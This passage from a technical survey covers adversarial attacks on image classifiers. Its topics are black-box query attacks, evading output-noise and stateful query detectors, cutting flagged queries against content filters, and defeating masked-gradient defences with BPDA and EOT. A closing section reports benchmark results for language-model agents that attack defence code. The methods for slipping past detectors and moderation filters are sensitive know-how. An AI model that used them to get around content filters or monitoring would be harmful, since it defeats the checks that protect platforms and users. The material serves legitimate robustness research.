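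Because it needs no gradients, Square Attack can also expose weaknesses that white-box attacks miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues with an l2 budget of 2.5. The network's robust accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts, but 2.4% under one run of Square Attack.

### When the model returns only a label

Small changes to a picture that is well inside its correct class do not change the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) therefore starts from a picture that the target already mislabels and moves it towards the original. The starting picture can be random noise for an untargeted attack, or any picture that the target assigns to the chosen class for a targeted one.

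Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original the same, with a small move towards the original. The attacker keeps the new picture only if the model still labels it wrongly. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways move, about half of these sideways moves should leave the label wrong, so the attack shortens them when far fewer do.

The final changes are about as small as those of good white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. But reliably finding small changes takes over 100,000 queries, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023).

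Many of these queries test steps that are then discarded, although a failed step also shows where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failed and successful steps. The attack repeats three operations, which can be illustrated with the two-number classifier. The original (0.5, 0.2) is a "cat", and the attacker starts from (0, 0.2), a "dog".

- **Find the boundary by halving.** The midpoint (0.25, 0.2) is a dog, so the boundary lies between it and the original. The next midpoint, (0.375, 0.2), is a cat. Ten such queries locate the boundary at (0.3, 0.2) to within 0.0005. The distance to the original is now 0.2.
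- **Estimate the direction.** The attacker tries many tiny random moves from this point, adds those that give "dog" and subtracts those that give "cat". The cat-side moves cancel out except along the direction that leads away from "cat", which here is (−2, 3).
- **Move and search again.** A step of length 0.2 in that direction leads to (0.19, 0.37), well inside "dog". Halving the line from there back to the original finds a boundary point at a distance of 0.126. The smallest possible distance is 0.111.

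The attacker uses 100 queries to estimate the direction in the first round and more in later rounds. If the first long step in the second half of a round puts the input back in the correct class, the attacker halves the step until the model misclassifies the input again.

After 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, the median l2 change was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the gap had narrowed to 0.13 against 0.27. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained difficult. HopSkipJump's median l-infinity change was still 0.091 (about 23/255) after 20,000 queries, whereas an untargeted attack reached 0.017 after 5,000.

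### Comparing query counts

The table gives ImageNet results from Ilyas and colleagues (NES), Andriushchenko and colleagues (Square Attack), and Debenedetti and colleagues (the remaining rows). RayS is a label-only attack that flips the sign of the change to the image within rectangular regions.

| Attack | Answers used | Goal | Network | Budget | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
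| NES | all scores | targeted | Inception-v3 | l∞, 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES, partial information | top label and its score | targeted | Inception-v3 | l∞, 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| NES, labels only | top label | targeted | Inception-v3 | l∞, 0.05 | 90% | 2,700,000 |
| Square Attack | all scores | untargeted | Inception-v3 | l∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | 24 |
| Square Attack | all scores | untargeted | ResNet-50 | l∞, 0.05 | 100% | 11 |
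| Square Attack | all scores | untargeted | Inception-v3 | l2, 5 | 92.9% | 385 |
| Boundary Attack | top label | untargeted | ResNet-50 | l2, 10 | 50% | 4,555 |
| HopSkipJump | top label | untargeted | ResNet-50 | l2, 10 | 50% | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | top label | untargeted | ResNet-50 | l∞, 8/255 | 50% | 3,591 |
| RayS | top label | untargeted | ResNet-50 | l∞, 8/255 | 50% | 328 |

The 50% figures follow from the method of measurement, since Debenedetti and colleagues counted queries until the median change came within the budget.

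The 480-fold difference in queries between NES and Square Attack in the table doesn't measure their relative efficiency, because Square Attack accepts any wrong label while NES needs a particular one. The first three rows can be compared fairly because they share the same goal, budget and network. In those rows, the attack without access to scores needed more than 200 times as many queries, although later label-only methods are much more efficient than that one.

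The success rate matters because researchers usually count queries only for the pictures on which an attack succeeds. In the l2 test on Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and a rival called SimBA averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of pictures, compared with 7.1% for Square Attack. SimBA's average was lower because it left out the hard pictures. On the pictures that both attacks and a third one solved, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

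Even the same attack can need different numbers of queries in different experiments. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, the median l2 change fell to 10 after 4,555 queries. In Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's experiments, also on a 50-layer ResNet, it was still about 32 after 5,000. Different starting pictures or settings could explain the gap, which is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

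These queries would cost little. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries would cost about $22 and 2.7 million about $6,500. The larger attack would have taken 25 hours under Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests per minute.

### Adding noise to the answers

A defender can make scores less useful to an attacker by adding random noise to them. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) adds normally distributed noise to the returned probabilities. The top label rarely changes unless two classes are nearly tied, so the noise does little harm to honest users.

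Finite differences are very sensitive to this noise because they divide a tiny difference by a tiny step. ZOO uses h = 0.0001, which makes the true difference for x₁ in the two-number example 0.0004. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score, the noise in the difference is about 0.014, and the attacker's estimate of the slope is 2 plus or minus 71.

The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. Averaging k answers divides the noise by √k, so reducing the error from 71 to 1 takes about 5,000 repetitions. A larger step needs far fewer queries. With h = 0.01, a single pair gives an estimate of 2 plus or minus 0.7. On a real network, however, the estimate from a larger step may differ from the local slope. When Park and colleagues increased h on MNIST, ZOO did slightly better against the defended network but much worse against the undefended one.

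On 100 ImageNet images, noise with the same standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the success rate of the NES attack from 100% to 73% and that of Bandits from 92% to 58%. Raising the standard deviation to 0.1 reduced the rates to 2% and 7%, respectively. Park and colleagues do not make clear whether these attackers averaged the model's answers.

Their evidence on averaging is mixed. Averaging let ZOO succeed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the optimiser was Newton's method, but not when it was Adam. They only doubled the query limit for attackers who averaged, although averaging ten answers per picture takes ten times as many queries. They suspect that the attack did worse at higher noise levels because it had too few queries.

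They also argue that averaging can never remove the error completely, because the attacker's loss uses logarithms, and the average logarithm of a noisy probability differs from the logarithm of the true one. This applies only to an attacker who averages the losses. Because the noise has a mean of zero, an attacker who averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm can get as close to the true loss as the number of queries allows. Output noise therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't remove any adversarial examples.

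The noise also affects label-only attacks to some extent, because they mostly query inputs near the boundary, where two classes are almost tied and a little noise can change the label. They too have to repeat queries or make larger test moves. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence intended to withstand score-based attackers who adapt to it.

### Detecting the search

Every attack described above sends the target long runs of similar pictures. Two consecutive Square Attack queries with 50-pixel squares differ in at most about 10% of their pixels, even when the attack undoes one square and tries another. A stateful defence stores past queries and compares each new query with them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes such a defence as a feature extractor, a similarity measure, a store of queries and a threshold.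 If a new picture is too similar to a stored one, the service can reject it or ban the account. The same check can catch attackers who are training a surrogate, because they also send slightly shifted copies of earlier pictures.

An early version used a neural network to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, then compared that list with those of other queries from the same account. An attacker can get around this check by buying more accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) searches the whole stream of queries instead. It slides a fixed-size window across each picture and uses a one-way hash function to turn each stretch of pixels into a string of bits. A selection of these strings serves as the picture's fingerprint, and pictures with many strings in common are probably near-duplicates. Looking up matching strings takes about the same time however many queries the service has stored.

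According to the 2023 paper on stateful defences, Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, but those attacks made no effort to avoid it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) introduces a label-only attack, one version of which randomises its queries so that their fingerprints no longer match. With its official ImageNet settings, which raise an alarm at 25 matches, Blacklight detected none of the randomised attacks, compared with 95% of the runs of one rival attack and all runs of the others. This is good evidence that a fixed fingerprint is easy to avoid, but a detection rate of 0% does not mean that every attack found an adversarial example.

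The defender could lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that honest customers also send near-duplicates, such as successive stills from a security camera. It proposes a detector that also uses changes in the target's scores over time.

Another approach, boundary detection, flags accounts that send many pictures close to a decision boundary. The same 2026 paper argues that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably close to success. This is true of an attacker who starts from the original picture, but much less so of HopSkipJump, which reaches the boundary in its first few queries and then uses thousands more to get closer to the original, so a detector would have plenty of time to act. After 1,000 queries in a targeted attack on ImageNet, its boundary points were still at a median l2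 distance of 72 from the original.

### When failed queries cost more

So far every query has counted the same. That suits a service that charges a fixed fee, but not a filter whose job is to catch forbidden content. Someone who uploads a holiday photograph to a social network attracts no attention, whereas a few rejected uploads may get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose the cost

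Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_flagged counts the queries that the target assigns to a forbidden class, c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. In the ImageNet tests above, with the original class treated as the forbidden one, 54% of HopSkipJump's queries in the l2 test were flagged, as were 84% of the Boundary Attack's and 74% of RayS's. HopSkipJump's result is unsurprising, since random moves from a point on the boundary land on the forbidden side about half the time.

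The halving search is easier to improve. It needs about ten queries to locate a boundary to one part in 1,000, and about five of them are flagged. An attacker can instead start on the permitted side and move towards the original in up to 1,000 small steps, stopping at the first flagged answer. This may take hundreds of queries, but only one is flagged. If the attacker takes larger steps first and then smaller ones, two or three queries are flagged, but far fewer are needed in total.

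Debenedetti and colleagues used such searches to cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, depending on the attack and the task. Their version of RayS made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original but 2.1 to 3.4 times more unflagged ones, which would often be a worthwhile trade-off for an attacker. It also made 2.2 times fewer flagged queries against a commercial filter for sexual images.

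Trading flagged queries for unflagged ones works poorly for HopSkipJump, because the random moves that estimate the direction need many more queries to avoid the flagged side of the boundary. The stealthy version made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but 350 to 1,400 times more unflagged ones. For the l2 result in the table, even the best end of both ranges would mean about 420 fewer flagged queries and about 280,000 more unflagged ones. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query is over 650 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

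*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these attacks for treating unflagged queries as hardly mattering, which can lead to millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. It proposes attacks that minimise a weighted total of flagged and unflagged queries, whatever their relative weights. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), by contrast, objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. By the figures above, stealthy RayS would still need roughly 100 flagged queries for a typical picture, several times the number at which many services would close an account.

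Evading one kind of monitoring can also make an attack easier to detect with the other. An attacker who avoids flagged queries by taking many small steps sends more near-duplicates, which makes the search easier for a stateful defence to detect. Randomising the pictures to avoid matching fingerprints means each answer reveals less about the boundary, so the attacker will probably need more queries, including more flagged ones.

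## Why a defence can look stronger than it is: masked gradients and adaptive attacks

On one MNIST network, Square Attack found far more adversarial examples than PGD, even though PGD used the network's weights and Square Attack used only the network's output scores. PGD did worse because it follows the gradient, which was a poor guide to where the adversarial examples were. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

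A network can learn to mask its gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only when the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, whether or not the designer intended it. They describe three kinds (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and give a way to attack each.

### Shattered gradients: replace the step that has no slope

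A gradient is shattered if it is wrong or does not exist, usually because the defence includes a step that has no useful slope. For example, suppose a defence rounds each value to the nearest 0.1 before the two-number classifier computes 2x₁ − 3x₂. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded value, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. The gradient of the whole system is the classifier's slopes multiplied by zero, so PGD never moves from (0.5, 0.2) and the classifier looks robust.

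For this input, rounding makes the attack easier. A change of 0.051 to each value gives (0.449, 0.251), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3). The score is then −0.1 and the answer is "dog". Without the defence, the attacker would need a change of 0.08.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) restores a usable gradient. Write g for the defence's transformation and f for the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). Most such transformations leave a picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

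∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the real defence and classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformed picture.
3. Apply this gradient to the original picture, as if the transformation had changed nothing.
4. Take a step, project the result back into the budget and repeat.

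With steps of 0.03, the example input first moves to (0.47, 0.23), which still rounds to (0.5, 0.2). The second step moves it to (0.44, 0.26), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3), a point the classifier mislabels.

The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp when they computed gradients, but kept the real defence when they computed the model's answer. Using a stand-in for both means attacking a different model, and it was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence.

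Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that BPDA works only when the function it replaces is already almost differentiable. If the replacement behaves differently from the original function, it can send the search in the wrong direction.

### Stochastic gradients: average over the random draws

A defence that randomly resizes each picture, or randomly switches off parts of the network, has a different gradient on every run. An attacker who computes only one gradient learns how to fool the defence under one set of random choices, and the next run will probably use a different set.

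Suppose the slope for one pixel value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the right sign about 58% of the time. The average of n draws has a standard deviation of 5/√n, so it has the right sign about 74% of the time with 10 draws and about 98% of the time with 100.

The attacker may not need 100 draws, because correct changes to many pixels can outweigh wrong changes to others. In the earlier linear example, changing each of 3,072 values by 8/255 could overturn a cat score of 0.5 if about 76% of the changes had the right sign. If every slope were as noisy as this one, a single draw would lower the score by about 0.15 on average. Averaging 13 draws would lower it by about 0.51, just enough to change the answer.

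Expectation over Transformation (EOT) applies this averaging to the whole gradient. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ 𝔼ₜ[f(t(x))] = 𝔼ₜ[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

At each step, the attacker draws n transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and uses the average gradient to update the picture. The draws should be new each time. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack on a random resizing defence had failed because it used a small, fixed set of draws and overfitted to them. To check that their own successes did not depend on lucky draws, they counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

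Restarting an attack from many random points does not replace averaging, since each run still follows noisy gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients across 40 draws against one defence, its robust accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 35% under the same attack without averaging. That defence also had a non-differentiable step, so they used BPDA to compute each gradient and EOT to average the results.

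### Vanishing and exploding gradients: search where the defence does nothing

Some defences run a long calculation on each picture before classifying it, such as a search for the most similar picture that a generative model can produce. An attacker can in principle differentiate through the whole calculation, but this means multiplying the slopes of all its steps. Over 200 steps, slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the gradient vanishes, while slopes of 1.1 multiply to about 190 million, so it explodes.

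Reparameterisation avoids the long calculation. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

For any picture of the form x = h(z), the defended system's answer f(g(x)) is simply f(h(z)), so the attacker can search over z and never has to differentiate through g. To keep the result close to the original picture x₀, the attacker minimises

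‖h(z) − x₀‖₂² + c · ℓ(h(z)),

where ℓ is a penalty for failing to fool the classifier and c sets its weight, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Suppose a defence uses a slow iterative search to move every two-number input to the nearest point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.7. Every point on that line has the form h(z) = (z, 0.7 − z), and the defence does not move points already on it. The classifier's score on the line is 2z − 3(0.7 − z) = 5z − 2.1. The original input has z = 0.5 and a score of 0.4. Lowering z to 0.41 gives (0.41, 0.29), with a score of −0.05, so the classifier answers "dog".

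Real defences may not leave h(z) unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used this method against Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with a similar one from a generative model. They found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged, but the defence's actual search altered the pictures slightly, which undid the attack. They fell back on BPDA, which left the defence with 55% accuracy. They also used BPDA to break PixelDefend, the other defence they studied that relies on a long calculation.

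### Warning signs

An evaluator can often detect masked gradients before knowing their cause. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack. The many-step attack has the same budget and more chances to correct its course, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, which means that the extra information misled the search. The designers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model.
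- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. If 100,000 random changes include one that works, a search with a useful gradient should have found one too.
- A larger budget does not increase success. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so success cannot fall as the budget grows, and it should normally rise a good deal.

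The budget test can expose a flawed evaluation without a new experiment. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the published attacks on one generative classifier did not reduce its MNIST accuracy to 0% even with a budget of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so the remaining accuracy showed mainly that the attacks were weak.

None of these signs identifies the fault by itself. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the same classifier's random draws made it misclassify an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting a picture unchanged 14 times gives a 51% chance of at least one error. These random errors explain why trying thousands of random changes reduced the classifier's accuracy below 50%, which looked like a sign of masked gradients.

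An odd result may also come from a non-standard version of an attack. In another paper they examined, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss, although the two rates usually differ by only a few points. The defence's designers had intentionally left out the sign operation that l-infinity PGD normally uses. Cross-entropy gradients can be smaller than 0.00001 when a network is confident, so without the sign operation the attack barely changed the input.

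### The tallies of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, including every one that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: three on shattered gradients, two on stochastic ones and two on vanishing or exploding ones. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and Defense-GAN partly. One of the six was a measure for detecting adversarial examples, which its inventors had not proposed as a defence.

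The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below what its original paper claimed, although one paper had claimed only about 15% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to half the usual size.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each well below its published claim, though not necessarily to zero. Most of the thirteen added no robustness at all. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth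 did not reply.

We cannot infer from these tallies what share of all defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and researchers who try to break a defence and fail may never publish the attempt. The 2018 study is less affected because it covered every defence of the kind it examined at one conference. Defences also continued to fail after these studies. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them.

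### Why each defence needs its own attack

Most of the evaluations that Tramèr and colleagues overturned were serious attempts, and breaking the defences required no new techniques. In many of the original papers, researchers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to break the new one.

One detector shows why this fails. It adds random noise to each picture and rejects the picture if the scores change in an unusual way. It catches both PGD examples, which tend to make the network unusually confident, and Carlini-Wagner examples, which are so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the answer. Its designers also tested it against PGD with EOT, which makes an example stable under noise but leaves the network overconfident.

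Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a change that gave the attacked picture the same logits. A picture of a dog then had the scores of a typical cat, so the detector was unlikely to reject it. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The new attack reduced this to 17%, and to zero once the search also averaged the logits over random noise. This averaging (EOT) was necessary to reach zero, but it helped only because matching the logits was the right objective.

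Another mistake is to maximise a loss that can rise without bringing the attack closer to success. One defence had a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. The original adaptive attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a dog scores 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 2 for "fox". Adding 10 to every score raises the attacker's loss from 3 to 13, but "dog" still wins by 15 to 13. An attack could therefore maximise this loss perfectly and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over the others, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

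This second defence was well designed, showed no obvious sign of masked gradients and came with a sensible evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. A defence can therefore pass the tests for masked gradients and still be weaker than it appears, because an attack can use accurate gradients of the wrong loss.

Masked gradients and poor losses also undermine defences that add adversarial training. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combined defences were less robust than adversarial training alone.

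They conclude that no fixed attack can test every defence, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value and mirrors the picture before passing it to a classifier trained on mirrored pictures. BPDA would probably fail if it used the identity as the stand-in for both steps, because it would apply the gradient for the left side of the picture to the right side. But the defence doesn't make the classifier any more robust, because an attacker who replaces only the rounding and keeps the mirroring would avoid this problem.

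The same argument applies to AutoAttack. It had already been used on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues recommend treating older attacks as a sanity check and basing an evaluation on simple attacks that target the defence's weakest parts. One defence paper had combined four terms in its attack loss, and a simpler method reduced that defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%.

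### What a failed attack can prove

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful method to refute a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no method within the threat model works. Experiments cannot prove this, because they cover only the attacks that someone has tried.

Failed attacks are evidence that a defence is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the same attacks break flawed defences. Suppose that nine in ten new defences are flawed, and that an evaluation breaks 60% of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. Of 100 defences, 36 flawed and 10 sound ones would survive, so a defence that survived would still have a 78% chance of being flawed. If the evaluation broke 95% of the flawed defences, that chance would be about 31%.

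Tramèr and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend their estimates for the class-by-class detectors. They think a much stronger attack is unlikely because the defence is simple, its gradients look meaningful and their attack has few parts that could go wrong. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts reduced accuracy by only one more point. Their argument is reasonable, but it would not rule out a stronger attack with a better loss function, which the original evaluation had lacked.

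Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences in 2019, but described its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning. If the designer changes the defence after seeing the result, the old attack is no longer a valid test, and someone has to design a new one.

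In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) tried to make gradients even harder to recover. They combined a non-differentiable compression step with random distortion, so that g(x) would be far from x and the identity function would approximate g poorly. They reported that BPDA with EOT succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds.

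The defence stops this combination of attacks, but that isn't strong evidence of robustness. The identity is only one possible stand-in. Qiu and colleagues argue that the randomness would prevent an attacker from finding another. However, one version of their defence randomly resizes and pads pictures, and an attacker can differentiate through each resizing, so they would need a stand-in only for the compression. Qiu and colleagues also tested only targeted attacks, assuming that the defence would stop untargeted ones in the same way. Untargeted attacks are easier, so they may succeed often even if targeted attacks rarely do.

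### Can a language model do the evaluation?

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes skilled work, and much of the time goes on getting the defence to run. In the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them, according to Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidance.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can do this work as an agent that reads files, writes code and runs it. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered copies within a fixed budget. The attack counts as successful if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean pictures. Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, along with 24 defences that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

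In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The 13% figure is approximate because the paper gives the count as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%).

| Stage reached by the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent | Real defences, out of 51 |
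|---|---|
| Ran the defence correctly | 31 |
| Obtained a gradient | 22 |
| Made a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Made a many-step attack work | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences before it could test their robustness. Old software was a common obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Once the agent had a gradient, it broke half of the defences. But when the gradients were obfuscated, it never found the right remedy. In one case it wrote a replacement gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which did not show how to fool the classifier.

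Some of the published attacks on these defences may have been in the models' training data. That seems to have helped little, since even giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

A score of 100% is unrealistic under this success criterion. The benchmark includes networks trained on adversarial examples, and some of these networks are partly robust. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. Even an excellent attack on such a network would count as a failure, so the low scores partly reflect the strength of some defences.

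In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. Opus 4 did only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises, but its success rate on the real defences was more than twice as high. Models have improved considerably since then, so these rates are better treated as a minimum for current agents.

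Tramèr and colleagues had predicted that no automated tool would ever evaluate defences comprehensively. Their argument is convincing for a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, but it doesn't rule out an agent that studies each defence and writes a new attack for it. The 2025 agents could do this in principle, but they failed to recognise why a gradient was useless and to replace it, which is the part that requires the most adaptation.

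## Transforming and randomising the input

Many defences alter each picture before classifying it and leave the classifier unchanged. If an adversarial change depends on exact pixel values, a mild distortion may destroy it while keeping the picture recognisable to the network. Guo and colleagues tested five such operations on ImageNet. Cropping and total variation minimisation use random draws, as does image quilting in some of the tests.

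### Five operations and what they cost

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues used three bits, which gives eight levels about 36/255 apart. Most changes of 8/255 disappear because the altered value rounds to the same level as the original. But if pixel values are evenly spread, about 22% are close enough to a rounding boundary that the change pushes them across it, shifting them by a whole level. The average shift is therefore still 8/255 (22% of 36/255), so the perturbation would lower a linear classifier's score by about as much as it would without rounding.

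Milder rounding reduces accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. In a test by Sharad and colleagues on 200 ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 69.4% with five bits and to 68.0% with four.

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, one for each pattern, from coarse to fine. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. With a step size of 20, a coefficient of 52 rounds to 3 steps, which is 60 after decompression. A perturbation that lowers the coefficient to 51 has no effect, but one that lowers it to 49 changes the decompressed value to 40.

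The rounding step has to be large compared with the perturbation. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, calculate that changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 can move a coefficient by up to 8, so they use a step of 16 for the patterns that matter most to the network. Even this doesn't guarantee removal, because a change from 23 to 25 still moves the rounded value from 16 to 32. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the same rule would require a step of 128, which would erase much of the picture. Standard JPEG discards mainly fine detail because people barely notice its loss, but networks use some of that detail, so strong compression reduces accuracy on clean images. Guo and colleagues compressed at a quality of 75 out of 100.

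Cropping and rescaling change where a perturbation falls and how large it appears. Guo and colleagues take 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 picture, enlarge each to full size and average the network's predictions. Each crop covers 16% of the picture, so many miss part of the subject.

Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. It looks for the picture z that solves

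minimise ‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where x is the picture received, m is 1 for the values kept and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a single row, the values 0.50, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.52 have a total variation of 0.14, which flattening them would reduce to zero. A row that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6 whether it rises suddenly or gradually, so the method gains nothing by blurring an edge. It tends to remove ripples and keep outlines, but real textures such as fur are ripples too.

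Image quilting rebuilds the picture from the database of clean 5 × 5 pixel patches mentioned earlier. For each position, it uses the most similar patch or picks one of the ten most similar at random, then joins the patches along the least visible seams. The attacker has altered none of the pixels in the result, but can still influence it indirectly because the altered picture determines which patches the defence selects.

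All three of these more drastic operations reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Without a defence, ResNet-50 classified about 76% correctly. After retraining on transformed pictures, it scored 65.4% with crops, 66.3% with variation minimisation and 69.7% with quilting.

### From 60% to zero

Guo and colleagues first attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and then passed the altered pictures through each defence. The attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the transformation. Without a defence, three of the four attacks succeeded on nearly every picture, and the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 80% to 90%. The network classified 40% to 60% of the pictures correctly with averaging over 30 crops, and 30% to 40% with variation minimisation or quilting.

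They suspected that the transformations themselves were hurting the network's accuracy, so they retrained it on transformed pictures. With quilting, the retrained network classified 64% to 66% of the same altered pictures correctly, close to its accuracy on unaltered ones. The attacker had crafted those pictures on the old network, so the result partly measured whether the attack transferred to the new one. When the attacker used the retrained network instead, still without knowing about the transformation, much of the gain disappeared.

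| ResNet-50 accuracy | 30 crops | Variation minimisation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network attacked, transformation unknown | 40–60% | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| Retrained network, no attack | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Retrained network attacked, transformation unknown | 41–50% | 31–48% | 31–40% |

The three transformations scored 35% to 45% against DeepFool, while an early form of adversarial training scored 1.8%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because the attacker knew all of the adversarially trained defence but only part of theirs. They still expected variation minimisation and quilting to resist better-informed attackers, because both are random and hard to differentiate.

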